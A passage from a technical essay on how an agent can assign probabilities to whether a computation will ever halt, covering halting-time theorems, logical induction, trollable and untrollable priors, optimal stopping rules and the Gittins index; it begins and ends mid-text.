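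Now suppose a program could compute, from n and k, a wait after which fewer than 2^(n−k) of these programs were still going to halt. Running all of them for that long and counting those that halt gives a number within 2^(n−k) of H_n, so another n − k bits are enough to correct it. Together with a short description of k, this specifies H_n in about k bits fewer than it needs, which is a contradiction once k is above some constant. For every such k, the computed wait is therefore too short for every n.

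Both theorems are true, although this conclusion looks like the opposite of Calude and Stay's, which gives a computable T for every N and k. The bound 2^(−k) is a probability under a postulated distribution over times in Calude and Stay's theorem, but a share of programs in Bienvenu and colleagues'. An agent that wants to be right about a random program needs a bound on the share of programs.

The argument applies to any method, since one can count the method's "halts" answers instead of the programs that have halted. Bienvenu and colleagues conclude that every algorithm gives a wrong answer, or none, on a positive fraction of programs at all large enough lengths. Letting the algorithm toss coins does not remove the errors, even when they are averaged over the tosses. Every algorithm's error rate also reaches or comes close to some positive ε at infinitely many lengths, where ε depends only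 on the machine.

They also prove that, for any ε, some algorithm has an error rate of at most about ε at infinitely many lengths. The algorithm waits until a share r of the programs has halted, rather than for a fixed time, and then declares all the others non-halting. This works if r is just below the highest level that the share of halting programs keeps returning to as the length n grows. Such an r exists and can be written with finitely many digits, but nobody has a general way to compute it. The algorithm also has to avoid lengths at which the share never reaches r, because there it would wait forever.

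The wait needed for all but a given share of halting programs to finish can be bounded using the busy beaver function BB(n), here the longest running time of any halting program of at most n bits. Bienvenu and colleagues show that leaving at most 2^(n−k) of these programs unfinished takes at least BB(k − K(k|n) − d) steps, where K(k|n) is the length of the shortest description of k given n, and d is a constant. Since k can be described in roughly log₂ k bits, the argument of BB in this bound is close to k. They also show that BB(k + K(n) + d′) steps are enough, where K(n) is the length of the shortest description of n and d′ is another constant. When k is half of n, the extra terms shrink to a constant. After BB(50) steps, for example, about 2⁵⁰ programs of up to 100 bits are still going to halt, within a constant factor.

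If S matches the actual frequencies among long programs, it therefore falls to 2^(−k) only at around BB(k). Because BB outgrows every computable function, S approaches zero more slowly than any computable function that approaches zero. The seemingly cautious agent with S(t) = 1/(1 + log₁₀ t) thus eventually becomes sure of non-halting too soon. The actual distribution of running times also violates Calude and Stay's postulate, because no program can compute how fast its tail shrinks.

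The theorems do not specify the constants, so the share of programs that every method misses could be one in ten or one in 10³⁰. In the second case, an agent that meets random programs will never notice the misses. The theorems rule out making the error arbitrarily small by waiting a computable amount of time, but they do not show that a figure of 0.96 after a reasonable wait is wrong.

### The prior

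The update needs w as well as S. The obvious choice for w is the fraction of programs that never halt, but Bienvenu and colleagues prove that on an optimal machine the share of halting programs among those of at most n bits has no limit as n grows. If a program computes a guess r_n of this share for each n, its guesses are wrong by more than some fixed amount at every large enough n.

Describing H_n takes n bits. If the guess were within 2^(−d) of the true share, n − d more bits would be enough to recover H_n from it, which is too few. To show that the true share has no limit, take a computable sequence of guesses that comes arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1 infinitely often. If the true share had a limit, these guesses would also come arbitrarily close to the true share infinitely often, which the first argument rules out.

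By contrast, on a machine whose valid programs never extend one another, the share of N-bit strings that halt approaches zero, because a long string is increasingly likely to extend a shorter program that has already halted. On such a machine, w should be close to 1 for long strings before the run starts. Calude and Stay also mention a suggestion by Langdon and Poli that on one machine about N^(−1/2) of the N-bit programs halt, which would be 10% at 100 bits and 1% at 10,000. A machine that followed this formula could not be optimal, because its halting share would converge to a limit as N grows.

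An error in w matters less than an error in S. The update divides the odds w/(1 − w) by S(t). When S(t) = 0.01, an agent that starts at w = 0.1 instead of 0.2 ends at 0.92 rather than 0.96. But if the true S(t) is 0.5 and an agent with w = 0.2 uses 0.01, it ends at 0.96 when it should be at 0.33.

### Success on a one-sided tape

A well-known result in Hamkins and Miasnikov's *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (2013) seems to contradict all this. The paper describes a fast algorithm that correctly decides halting for almost all Turing machines. For any percentage below 100, the algorithm decides more than that percentage of n-state machines once n is large enough.

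Hamkins and Miasnikov use machines whose tape is endless in one direction only. The head starts on the leftmost cell. If it tries to move left from there, it falls off and the computation ends without reaching the halt state, which they count as not halting. Half of all machines do this on the first step.

Most Turing machines with a huge number of states and a one-sided tape soon run their heads off the edge. Each of the early steps almost always leads to a state that the machine has not used before, and the table entry for a new state is as likely to move the head left as right, whatever has happened so far. The head therefore moves like a random walk, which reaches the edge of a one-sided tape with probability 1. About 92% of such walks fall off within 100 steps, and it takes about 6,400 steps to lose 99% of them. The algorithm runs an n-state machine for at most n steps. If the head falls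 off or the machine halts before any state repeats, the algorithm can determine whether the machine halts.

Almost none of the machines decided in this way do anything substantial. If falling off the tape counted as halting, almost every machine would halt rather than fail to halt, and the algorithm would be equally successful. Hamkins and Miasnikov show that the same method decides other well-known undecidable questions for almost all machines, such as whether a machine halts on only finitely many inputs, which must be true if it falls off the tape after reading a few cells.

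The argument fails on a tape that is endless in both directions, because there is no edge. Hamkins and Miasnikov can then guarantee only a much smaller easy set, the machines whose tables never mention the halt state. Each of the 2n table entries avoids it with probability n/(n + 1), so the share of these machines is

(n/(n + 1))^(2n), which approaches 1/e², or about 13.5%.

They left open whether a method could do as well on a two-sided tape as on a one-sided one, and Bienvenu and colleagues still described the question as open in 2015.

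This is consistent with the limits on optimal machines, because a list of n-state tables is a very wasteful programming language. As n grows, nearly all the bits in a table describe states that the machine never reaches. On an optimal machine built in the usual way, each other language has a fixed prefix that switches to it. If the prefix is 20 bits long, about one program in a million starts with it at every length, so the share of programs that are hard programs of that language does not shrink to zero as length grows.

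Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, calls this kind of case "an anomaly stealing the result". His example is SpaciousC++, a language in which a program runs as ordinary C++ if its first half consists of spaces and otherwise halts immediately. Every C++ program has an equivalent in SpaciousC++, but a tester that only checks for the spaces is right about nearly all programs. If a language lets programs carry raw data at the end of their files, however, every tester that never answers wrongly must leave undecided at least a fixed positive share, set by the language, of the programs up to any large enough size. Valmari considers whether a program halts when given its own text as input.

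In *Universality and Almost Decidability*, Calude and Desfontaines (2015) construct one universal machine whose halting can be decided for almost all programs and another for which this is impossible. The first takes a number x as its program. If x is the square of y, it runs program y of an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it halts at once. Only 1,000 of the first million numbers are squares, so "halts" is the right answer for at least 99.9% of them. The second machine runs program 1 on every odd number, program 2 on every number divisible by 2 but not 4, program 3 on every number divisible by 4 but not 8, and so on, so each program runs on a fixed share of the numbers. Suppose a method was right on a set containing almost all numbers and could recognize that set. The set would include at least one copy of every program, so the method could decide whether any program halts, which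 is impossible.

They also consider an agent whose program lies outside the easy set. On the machine with the squares, this is a program whose number is a square. The square-numbered programs that halt and those that don't both have density zero among all programs, so neither density nor the 99.9% figure gives the agent a reason to prefer either answer. Calude and Desfontaines list what to conclude in this case as an open problem.

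### Halting quickly or running extremely long

In the LessWrong thread, the commenter who wanted a theory of trading computing time for information announced that Calude had solved the halting problem. A reader took this to mean that if a random program has run for some number of steps without halting, it is unlikely to halt on a supercomputer either, because halting times have low density. The reader concluded that almost all programs either halt quickly or run for a very long time. The commenter agreed and added that the result gives a halting probability for a particular machine, given the number of steps already run.

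The reader's "a very long time" is more accurate than the "never" in the title of Calude and Stay's paper. On an optimal machine, a positive share of all programs halt after any given computable cut-off, and they finish on the scale of the busy beaver function. But the reader's reason is wrong. The machine that idles before starting shows that a low density of halting times does not make a program unlikely to halt within the supercomputer's extra steps.

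A better reason needs no distribution over times. Any increasing sequence of times, such as 10, 10³, 10⁹, 10²⁷ and so on, divides the wait into gaps, and a program halts in at most one of them. At most 100 gaps can each have more than 1% of the N-bit programs halting in them, because 101 such gaps would account for more than 100% of the programs. In every other gap, at most 1% of the programs halt. If at least 20% of the programs never halt, a program still running at the start of such a gap has at most a 5% chance of halting before the end of it. The limit of 100 holds however fast the sequence grows.

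The argument does not show which gaps are busy, and any computer can run programs through only the first few. An agent can test those few by drawing 1,000 random programs that are still running after a million steps, running them to a billion steps, and counting how many halt. If 50 do, the chance that another program drawn the same way will halt by a billion steps is about 5%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

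The reader also noticed, correctly, that a bounded version of Chaitin's Ω, such as the share of programs that halt within 10⁵⁰ steps, is computable even though Ω is not. The reader concluded that one could solve the halting problem "well enough" in a bounded universe. This works for bets with a deadline. If a ticket pays when the program halts within a billion steps, the agent can estimate its value from its 1,000 runs, to any accuracy it is willing to compute. If the ticket pays if the program ever halts, the same runs give only a lower bound on its value, and the agent cannot use a larger sample run for the same billion steps to estimate how much to add for programs that halt later.

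## Assigning probabilities to unproved non-halting

An agent that bets on many programs must also keep its probabilities consistent. If program A halts whenever program B does, the agent must consider A at least as likely to halt as B. If it is almost sure that a program never halts on input 7, it can't also expect that program to halt on every input. To meet such constraints, the agent needs a system of beliefs about mathematical claims in general.

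### Certainty about every theorem

Probability theory requires that if A implies B, the probability of A is at most the probability of B. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows how strong this requirement is. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, because in logic any statement implies a true mathematical statement. A reasoner who is sure that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be equally sure of the digit, even without having calculated it.

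The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gives "this Turing machine halts" as an example of a claim that classical probability theory can't treat as uncertain. The exception is when the formal theory in use proves neither that the machine halts nor that it never halts.

Logicians call a set of probabilities coherent with a theory if every theorem has probability 1, every sentence the theory refutes has probability 0, and, whenever the theory proves that two sentences can't both be true, the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of their probabilities. No program that always answers can meet even the first two conditions. If one did, we could write a program R that runs it to get the probability of "R prints 1", then prints 0 if that probability is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Since R halts, the theory can prove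 what it prints. If the probability was above 1/2, the theory refutes the sentence, so it should have been 0. Otherwise the theory proves the sentence, so it should have been 1. The same argument shows that no program that always answers can distinguish theorems from refuted sentences.

A computable reasoner can still respect the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", which it can check with finite truth tables. It can also revise its probabilities forever so that they become coherent in the limit. According to *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Abram Demski proposed a method of this kind in 2012.

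Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, it allows a reasoner to give probability 1 both to "this program prints 0" and to "this program prints 1" until the run ends. A good reasoner would notice long before then that the two probabilities should add up to at most 1.

### The cost of becoming certain

If a program never halts, an agent that keeps updating on the fact that the program hasn't halted yet becomes arbitrarily confident that it never will. In 1964, the logician Haim Gaifman proposed more generally that a reasoner's probability for a true Π1 sentence should approach 1 as the reasoner checks more of the sentence's cases.

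An agent can easily converge to the right answer about whether a single program halts by saying "never halts" until the run ends. But Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that this policy causes errors on other kinds of claims. According to MIRI's *New report*, an agent that converges to probability 1 on true Π1 sentences and satisfies some plausible coherence properties must have arbitrarily low limiting probabilities on some short true Π2 sentences.

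One version of the argument needs only these assumptions:

- A program computes the reasoner's estimates P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on for every sentence, and the estimates for each sentence approach a limit.
- If two sentences contradict each other, their limits add up to at most 1.
- Every true Π1 sentence has the limit 1.

Let Q be a program that contains a copy of its own text and takes a positive whole number k as input, and let A be the sentence "Q halts on every input". Q computes Pₘ(A) for m = k + 1, k + 2 and so on, and halts as soon as it finds a value below 1/k.

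1. Suppose Q runs forever on some input k. Then "Q never halts on input k" is a true Π1 sentence, so its limit is 1. It contradicts A, so the limit for A is 0. But then some estimate after the k-th is below 1/k, and Q halts on k after all.
2. Q therefore halts on every input, and A is true. For every k, some estimate after the k-th is below 1/k, so the limit for A is 0.

The reasoner ends up certain that a true sentence is false. The sentence is ordinary and not long, since Q is only slightly longer than the program that computes the estimates.

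Suppose an agent watches Q run on input 1,000. The longer Q runs, the surer the agent becomes that Q never halts on that input, and the lower its probability for A falls. Once this probability is below 1/1,000, Q finds the low estimate and halts. The agent then corrects its opinion about input 1,000, but Q is still running on larger inputs, so its probability for A doesn't recover.

The agent's opinion about each input is eventually right, so the theorem doesn't count against waiting before betting on a single program. The agent errs on claims such as "this program answers every request", and no finite number of runs could reveal the error.

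Requiring full coherence makes the conflict worse. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no reasoner can have computable estimates, approach full coherence and satisfy Gaifman's condition all at once. A 2013 proposal by Hutter and others satisfies Gaifman's condition but has no computable approximation. Garrabrant and colleagues keep computable estimates and give up Gaifman's condition.

### A market in mathematical claims

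Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the sentence that day. A "deductive process" outputs theorems over time. On day n it might output every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, with a proof of at most n characters.

Each trader is a program that reads the prices on day n and places orders to buy or sell shares, using computing time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in every "plausible world", meaning every way of calling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses in these worlds are bounded but its possible gains are not. A market is a logical inductor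 if no trader with this limit on computing time exploits it.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day gains 50 cents a day once the theorem is published, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is published, they are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

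An older argument for the laws of probability says that a rational agent's prices should never allow a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is certain to lose the agent money. Only an agent that knows every theorem can meet this standard, because anyone who knows one more theorem than the agent can make a Dutch book against it. Logical induction weakens the standard by requiring only that no efficient trader with limited losses can make unlimited gains from the agent.

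The method must also handle programs designed to contradict it. For each day n, let Bₙ be a program that computes the day-n price of "Bₙ halts", halts if that price is below 50 cents, and otherwise loops forever. A trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other price would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

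"Logical Induction" proves that the price of "Bₙ halts" on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows, and comes so close that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below 50 cents. For large n, an agent with these beliefs is therefore nearly indifferent between $5 in cash and a ticket that pays $10 if Bₙ halts.

Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm caps each trader's losses and combines the traders into a single large one, adding more of them each day. It then sets prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the large trader could too, so no efficient trader can exploit it.

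The price of every sentence converges. If a price were below 40 cents infinitely often and above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. Similar arguments show that the limits are coherent.

### Patterns in halting

Garrabrant and colleagues prove three results about halting. Each concerns an infinite list of programs. An efficient method must be able to write down the n-th program by day n, but it doesn't have to run the program, which may take far longer.

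If every program on the list halts, the price of "program n halts" on day n approaches $1. Otherwise, the price would be below some level, say 90 cents, on infinitely many days. A trader could then buy one share below 90 cents, hold it until the program halted, and repeat, gaining at least 10 cents on each share and never risking more than 90 cents at a time. For example, program n might count to 10^(10ⁿ) and then halt. From some day on, the market would price "program n halts" near $1 on day n, without waiting for the count to finish.

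A reasoner that expected every program to halt would also pass this test, but the second result rules out such a reasoner. If, for each program on a list, the theory proves that it never halts, then the probability the market assigns on day n to "program n halts" approaches zero. This holds even though the individual proofs can be too long to find by day n.

Suppose 5% of the programs on a list halt and the rest provably don't. Suppose also that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a part of the list where the share that halts is different. Another of their theorems then implies that the price on day n of "program n halts" approaches 5 cents. Prices therefore come to match observed frequencies, as an agent's estimates do when it runs a sample of programs up to a deadline.

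The third result covers programs that never halt, whether or not the theory can prove it. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "program n halts within f(n) steps" approaches zero.

The deadline makes this possible because the theory can refute any false claim about a finite number of steps, using the record of the run up to the deadline. The claim stays short because it names f(n) without writing the number out. With f(n) = 2^(2ⁿ), the deadline on day 10 is 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, far more than any computer could feasibly run, but an efficient trader can still bet on the claim.

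If every program on a list halts, but the nth program takes more than f(n) steps, then as n grows, the price of the claim that the nth program halts within f(n) steps approaches zero, while the price of the claim that it halts at all approaches $1.

### The search for a contradiction

A logical inductor's probability that a program halts by a given deadline can differ permanently from its probability that the program halts at all. This happens for the program that searches for a contradiction in ZF set theory, assuming that ZF is consistent and that the inductor's deductive process publishes the theorems of ZF. The program never halts, but ZF can't prove this.

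The price of "the program halts" can't approach zero. If it did, a trader could buy one share when the price fell below 1/2, another when it fell below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on, spending less than $1 in total. Since ZF never refutes the sentence, there would always be a plausible world in which every share pays $1, so the trader's possible gains would be unlimited. The same argument applies to "the program never halts", so the limiting probability c that the program halts lies strictly between 0 and 1.

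The price of "the program halts within f(n) steps" approaches zero for every computable f. A ticket that pays $10 if the program ever halts keeps a value of 10c dollars, but a ticket with any computable deadline becomes almost worthless.

These probabilities are consistent because ZF can't rule out worlds that contain "non-standard" numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number. In some of these worlds, the search halts after a non-standard number of steps. The limiting probability c is the total probability of the worlds where this happens. No actual run could halt after a non-standard number of steps, so c is not a forecast of anything the agent might observe.

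The theorem also barely constrains c. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting probability of a sentence that the theory doesn't refute is at least C · 2^(−κ), where κ is the length in bits of the sentence's shortest description and C is a positive constant. The table of the 215-state machine that ZF can't settle takes about 4,192 bits, so the guaranteed minimum for that machine could be as low as 10^(−1262) times a constant. The actual value could be anywhere from that minimum to 0.3 or more, and it can differ between logical inductors.

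A logical inductor avoids the conclusion of the Sawin–Demski theorem by remaining uncertain about some true claims of non-halting. Suppose the inductor's theory proves only true claims, and the program Q, on input k, halts once the inductor's price for "Q halts on every input" falls below 1/k. If the theory refuted that sentence, its price would approach zero, so Q would halt on every input and the theory would have refuted a true sentence. The theory therefore doesn't refute it, and its price approaches some value d above zero. Q then runs forever on every large enough input k. For each such k, "Q never halts on input k" is true, but its limiting probability is at most 1 − d.

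A logical inductor gives up certainty about true claims of non-halting, but it can still become confident in a theory stronger than its own. Suppose ZFC is consistent and f is any computable function. On day n, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic assigns a probability to the claim that ZFC has no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) symbols, and this probability approaches 1 as n grows. Assuming that theories are consistent until someone finds a contradiction would give the same result, but a logical inductor can also identify inconsistent theories. On any efficiently generated list of them, its day-n probability that theory n is inconsistent also approaches 1, even if the shortest contradictions are too long to find by then.

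### Theorems in a misleading order

A simpler method than a market is for the reasoner to start with a computable prior over sentences and condition on each theorem as it arrives. Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that someone who chooses the order of the theorems can then push the reasoner's beliefs up and down forever without saying anything false.

The simplest version of the proof, which the post credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, starts with a prior that follows the logical rules for "and", "or" and "not" and gives every theorem a nonzero probability. Let x be a sentence whose probability the manipulator wants to lower.

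1. Some theorem y has a probability of at most 1/2 given x. Otherwise every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given x, and every refuted sentence would have one below 1/2. The prior would then give a way to tell theorems from refuted sentences, which the program R showed to be impossible.
2. Since y is a theorem, "x implies y" is a theorem too. The manipulator shows the reasoner this weaker theorem instead of y.
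3. Conditioning on it rules out the cases in which x is true and y is false. They make up at least half of the probability of x and none of the probability of "not x", so the odds of x fall by at least half.

If x starts at even odds, ten such theorems lower its probability to less than 0.1%. The manipulator can then use theorems of the form "not x implies y" to raise it above 99.9%, and repeat the process.

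If x is the statement that a certain program halts, an agent that first valued the $10 ticket at $5 now values it at less than one cent. The program might still halt, after a run too long for anyone to have seen its end yet. A proof that it halts would eventually correct the agent's error, but only after the agent had sold the ticket.

It is natural for the reasoner to respond this way, because learning an unexpected consequence of a claim often makes the claim less plausible. The post's example is the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The proof uses the axiom of choice, and someone who learns of the paradox may come to doubt the axiom. A manipulator exploits this response by showing the reasoner only the surprising consequences of one side.

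An agent's own proof search might happen to produce theorems in a misleading order, even without a manipulator. One commenter suggested that if a prover always followed "x implies y" with the matching theorem for "not x", the probability would keep fluctuating but stay within a range. The post also reports a suggestion that the reasoner should model how the theorems were chosen. Someone who draws balls from a pit would reach different conclusions about their colours if another person had picked the balls.

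The prices of a logical inductor, which doesn't condition a fixed prior on theorems, converge for any computable order in which the deductive process lists theorems. A price can still be wrong by a large amount before it converges.

### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a Bayesian method that avoids endless swings, as *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) explains. His prior describes the order in which the reasoner hears sentences as well as which sentences are true:

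1. Give every sentence s a positive weight μ(s), with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Draw sentences at random by weight, discarding any that contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not".
3. Treat the resulting list as the order in which the world will announce sentences. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears anywhere on the list.

When the reasoner sees a proof of s, it conditions on "s is the next sentence on the list" instead of just on s. The manipulator's argument no longer works, because the reasoner is conditioning on the announcement of s.

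While the announcements haven't settled x, x could be the next sentence drawn, so its probability is at least μ(x). Likewise, "not x" could come next, so the probability of x is at most 1 − μ(not x). If μ(x) and μ(not x) are both 1/1,000, the probability of an unsettled x stays between 0.1% and 99.9%, whatever theorems are announced.

The probability of x also converges. Some finite set of sentences, including x and "not x", has nearly all the weight, so in the random drawing x or its negation will almost certainly come up before any sentence outside the set. There are only finitely many combinations of true and false within this set, so the announcements eventually stop ruling any out. After that, new announcements barely change the probability of x. The limit depends only on which sentences are eventually announced, not on their order. If these include every theorem of Peano arithmetic,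 the limit is fully coherent with Peano arithmetic.

The lower bound gives little protection to sentences with little weight. If μ(x) is one in a billion, a manipulator can still make the agent nearly certain that x is false, at least for a while. The proof of convergence doesn't give a time by which this must stop, because the agent can't generally tell when the announcements will rule out no more combinations.

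Eisenstat's prior also gives up Gaifman's condition. If a program never halts and the announced theorems never settle whether it does, the limiting probability of "never halts" is at most 1 minus the weight of "halts", so an agent with this prior keeps some doubt that the program runs forever, as a logical inductor does.

### No guarantee by a given day

No result about logical inductors guarantees how accurate a price is on a particular day, because a market that is a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. Every price could be zero for the first billion days and all the theorems would still hold, so an agent that has to value a ticket on day 1,000 can't rely on them.

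A better algorithm can't remove this problem completely. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence, a day from which the reasoner's probability for that sentence stays within 1/4 of its limit. The probability on that day would be above 1/2 for every theorem and below 1/2 for every refuted sentence, but no program can separate theorems from refuted sentences. So for any computable schedule, every computable reasoner that is coherent in the limit converges later than scheduled on some sentences.

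The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues is also slow for more ordinary reasons. It finds prices by brute force, and even 20 sentences priced in whole cents have 101²⁰ possible combinations of prices, or about 10⁴⁰. It also adds traders gradually. If it added one each day in order of program length, a trader with a 50-bit program might not join for about 10¹⁵ days, and until then the market could keep missing the pattern that this trader exploits.

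Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also point out that it doesn't select which claims to reason about. An agent with one ticket wants to spend its computing time on one program, but the algorithm can't favour the claims that the agent's choice depends on.

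## Acting while a computation may never answer

An agent with a no-answer probability and an assumption about running times can use them to decide how long to wait. Suppose a program's answer adds 100 to the agent's utility, each step of running the program subtracts 0.1, and the prior probability that the program halts is 0.5. The agent can give up at any time, but it then gains nothing and still loses 0.1 for each step it ran.

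### When to give up

As in the update on silence, let w be the no-answer probability before the run and S(t) the probability that a halting program is still running after t steps. If the program hasn't halted by step t, the probability that it halts at the next step is

q(t) = (1 − w) · (S(t) − S(t + 1)) / (w + (1 − w) · S(t)).

With a prize R and a cost c per step, one more step gains q(t) · R on average and costs c. The agent should therefore continue while

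q(t) · R > c.

In the example this means continuing while q(t) is above 0.001. The steps already paid for make no difference.

Suppose a halting program has a 0.01 chance of stopping at each step, so S(t) = 0.99^t. Then q(t) is 0.01 times the probability that the program ever halts. The agent gives up when that probability falls below 10%, which happens after 219 steps.

Suppose instead that S(t) = 1/(1 + t). Half of all halting programs then stop at the first step, but a few run for a very long time. The formula simplifies to q(t) = 1/(t + 2)², which is above 0.001 while t + 2 is below 31.6, so the agent gives up after 30 steps.

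The two agents have the same prize, cost and prior, but one waits seven times as long as the other. Choosing a deadline based on the wrong assumption substantially reduces the average net gain.

| Deadline | Net gain if S(t) = 0.99^t | Net gain if S(t) = 1/(1 + t) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | 10.2 | 46.7 |
| 219 steps | 29.1 | 38.5 |

A long tail of running times can call for a longer wait when the prize is large. If the prize is 1,000,000 instead of 100, the agent with S(t) = 0.99^t waits 1,146 steps and the agent with S(t) = 1/(1 + t) waits 3,161. A large prize makes even a tiny chance of halting worth waiting for, and tiny chances last much longer under S(t) = 1/(1 + t).

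An agent can also be right to give up on a program that it thinks may halt. With S(t) = 1/(1 + log₁₀(t + 1)), close to the slow-falling assumption used earlier for the update on silence, the agent gives up after 44 steps while it still thinks the program has a 27% chance of halting, because the answer, though worth having, is likely to be too far away. With S(t) = 1/(1 + t), even an agent certain that the program will halt should give up after 998 steps. With S(t) = 0.99^t, by contrast, an agent certain that the program will halt should wait for as long as it takes, and only the possibility of non-halting produces a deadline.

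### Why one step ahead is enough

The rule compares giving up now with running for one more step and then giving up, so it ignores the possibility that a step which isn't worthwhile by itself leads to better ones. This can't happen in *monotone stopping problems*, where once the one-step comparison favours stopping, it favours stopping at every later stage, whatever the agent observes. The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* proves that looking one step ahead is optimal for such problems if they have a last stage.

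In the example the proof is short. The expected gain from waiting up to m more steps is the sum of

P(still running after t + k steps) · (q(t + k) · R − c)

for k from 0 to m − 1, where the probability is conditional on no answer by step t. Under both assumptions q(t) only falls. Once q(t) · R is below c, every term in the sum is negative, so no longer wait can help. If q(t) · R is above c, taking one more step already beats giving up.

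The textbook chapter shows that when a problem has no last stage, the one-step rule needs an extra condition to be optimal. Suppose stopping at stage n gives a reward of 1/(n + 1) and never stopping gives 2. An agent that only compares stopping now with stopping at the next stage stops at once and gets 1, although it could have had 2. The waiting problem avoids this failure because the prize is bounded and the total penalty for waiting grows without limit as the wait continues. The chapter proves that under these conditions a long enough deadline gives a result arbitrarily close to the best possible, so the one-step rule remains optimal.

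The rule fails if q(t) can rise. Suppose a program halts at step 50 if it halts at all. The first step has no chance of producing an answer, so an agent looking one step ahead gives up immediately. Waiting 50 steps would have had an expected gain of 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45. Real programs often behave like this, for example when they test one candidate solution after another and can halt only at the end of a test. The textbook chapter describes a better rule, which compares stopping now with stopping at each fixed later time. The comparison is exact for a single program because, until the answer arrives, the agent can observe only that the program is still running, so every possible plan amounts to a deadline for giving up.

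### Keeping a default ready

An agent usually gets something if it gives up. Suppose it can take a default action worth d at any time. An answer then improves its position by only R − d, so it should continue while

q(t) · (R − d) > c.

A default worth 40 shortens the wait from 219 steps to 161 when S(t) = 0.99^t, and from 30 steps to 23 when S(t) = 1/(1 + t).

This requires the default to stay available. Suppose the default is an offer worth 40 that lapses after step 20, and S(t) = 0.99^t. At step 20, waiting longer is worth about 24 on average to an agent with no fallback, so it should take the offer. If the offer stayed open, the agent would continue for up to 141 more steps. If the default must be computed, as with the quick neural networks in Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter, the agent may do best to compute it before starting anything that may never finish.

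### Running several programs in turn

Suppose an agent needs only one answer, which any of several programs could supply, and the programs halt independently of one another. If the agent can pause and resume them freely, and each program's q only falls, it should always run the program with the highest chance of halting at its next step. If two successive steps come from different programs, with chances p and p′ of halting, either order gives the same chance of an answer. But the second step is needed only if the first fails, so running the likelier one first lowers the expected number of steps.

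With one program of each type from the example, the agent first runs the one with S(t) = 1/(1 + t) for 13 steps. By then, that program's chance of halting at the next step has dropped to 1/225, below the other program's 1/200. The agent runs the other program for 23 steps, returns to the first for one step, and keeps alternating. It gives up on both after the same 30 and 219 steps as before.

Taking turns matters most with many programs that each either halt early or take very long. With ten programs for which S(t) = 1/(1 + t), running each for 30 steps before starting the next takes about 35 steps on average. Running one step of each, then a second step of each, and so on takes about five steps. Both methods find an answer 99.9% of the time.

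If each answer earns its own reward, the agent's problem resembles the textbook chapter's example of a lake with n fish. The angler gets a reward for each fish, but time spent fishing has a cost. If the rate of catching any given remaining fish never rises, the angler should leave once that rate times the number of fish left is no more than the cost of time. An agent that runs ten programs at once, at a total cost of 0.1 per step, can use the same rule. With S(t) = 0.99^t and a reward of 100 for each answer, it waits 458 steps if none has halted, but only 406 if four have halted by then.

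Looking one step ahead can fail again if only one answer counts and the answers differ in value. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) illustrates this with boxes that cost 1 each to open. The agent already has an open box worth 10 and will keep only one prize. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2 and is otherwise empty, while box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5 and is otherwise empty.

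Opening box 1 and then stopping gains 1/2 × (14 − 10) − 1 = 1 on average, while doing the same with box 2 gains 1/5 × (18 − 10) − 1 = 0.6. But an agent that opens box 1 first, and box 2 only if box 1 is empty, ends with 11.3 on average, whereas the opposite order gives 11.4. This is because an agent that has already found the 14 would lose on average by opening box 2 to look for the 18. The difference is small here, but Scully and Terenin note that it can be arbitrarily large in other examples.

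The solution is to ask, for each box, how large a sure prize would have to be to make opening the box pointless. This figure is the box's Gittins index g, and it solves

E[max(v − g, 0)] = cost of opening,

where v is the unknown prize. For box 1, 1/2 × (14 − g) = 1 gives g = 12. For box 2, 1/5 × (18 − g) = 1 gives g = 13. The agent opens the box with the highest index and stops when the best prize in hand exceeds every remaining index. A program whose q only falls has an index too. After t silent steps it is R − c/q(t), the default that would make the next step break even.

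These rules assume that the programs are independent. If two programs search for a counterexample to the same conjecture in different ways, one program's failure to halt so far is evidence that the other won't halt either, so the agent must update its beliefs about both.

### Where the missing probability goes

Some of the world models in AIXI's mixture are also programs that may never answer. To see how this affects AIXI's probabilities, suppose three programs agree with everything observed so far and have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

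1. The agent considers an action and gives it to all three programs as input.
2. The program with weight 0.6 computes for a while and predicts a green light. This adds 0.6 to the probability of green.
3. The program with weight 0.3 predicts a red light, which adds 0.3 to the probability of red.
4. The program with weight 0.1 enters an endless loop. It never adds its weight to anything.

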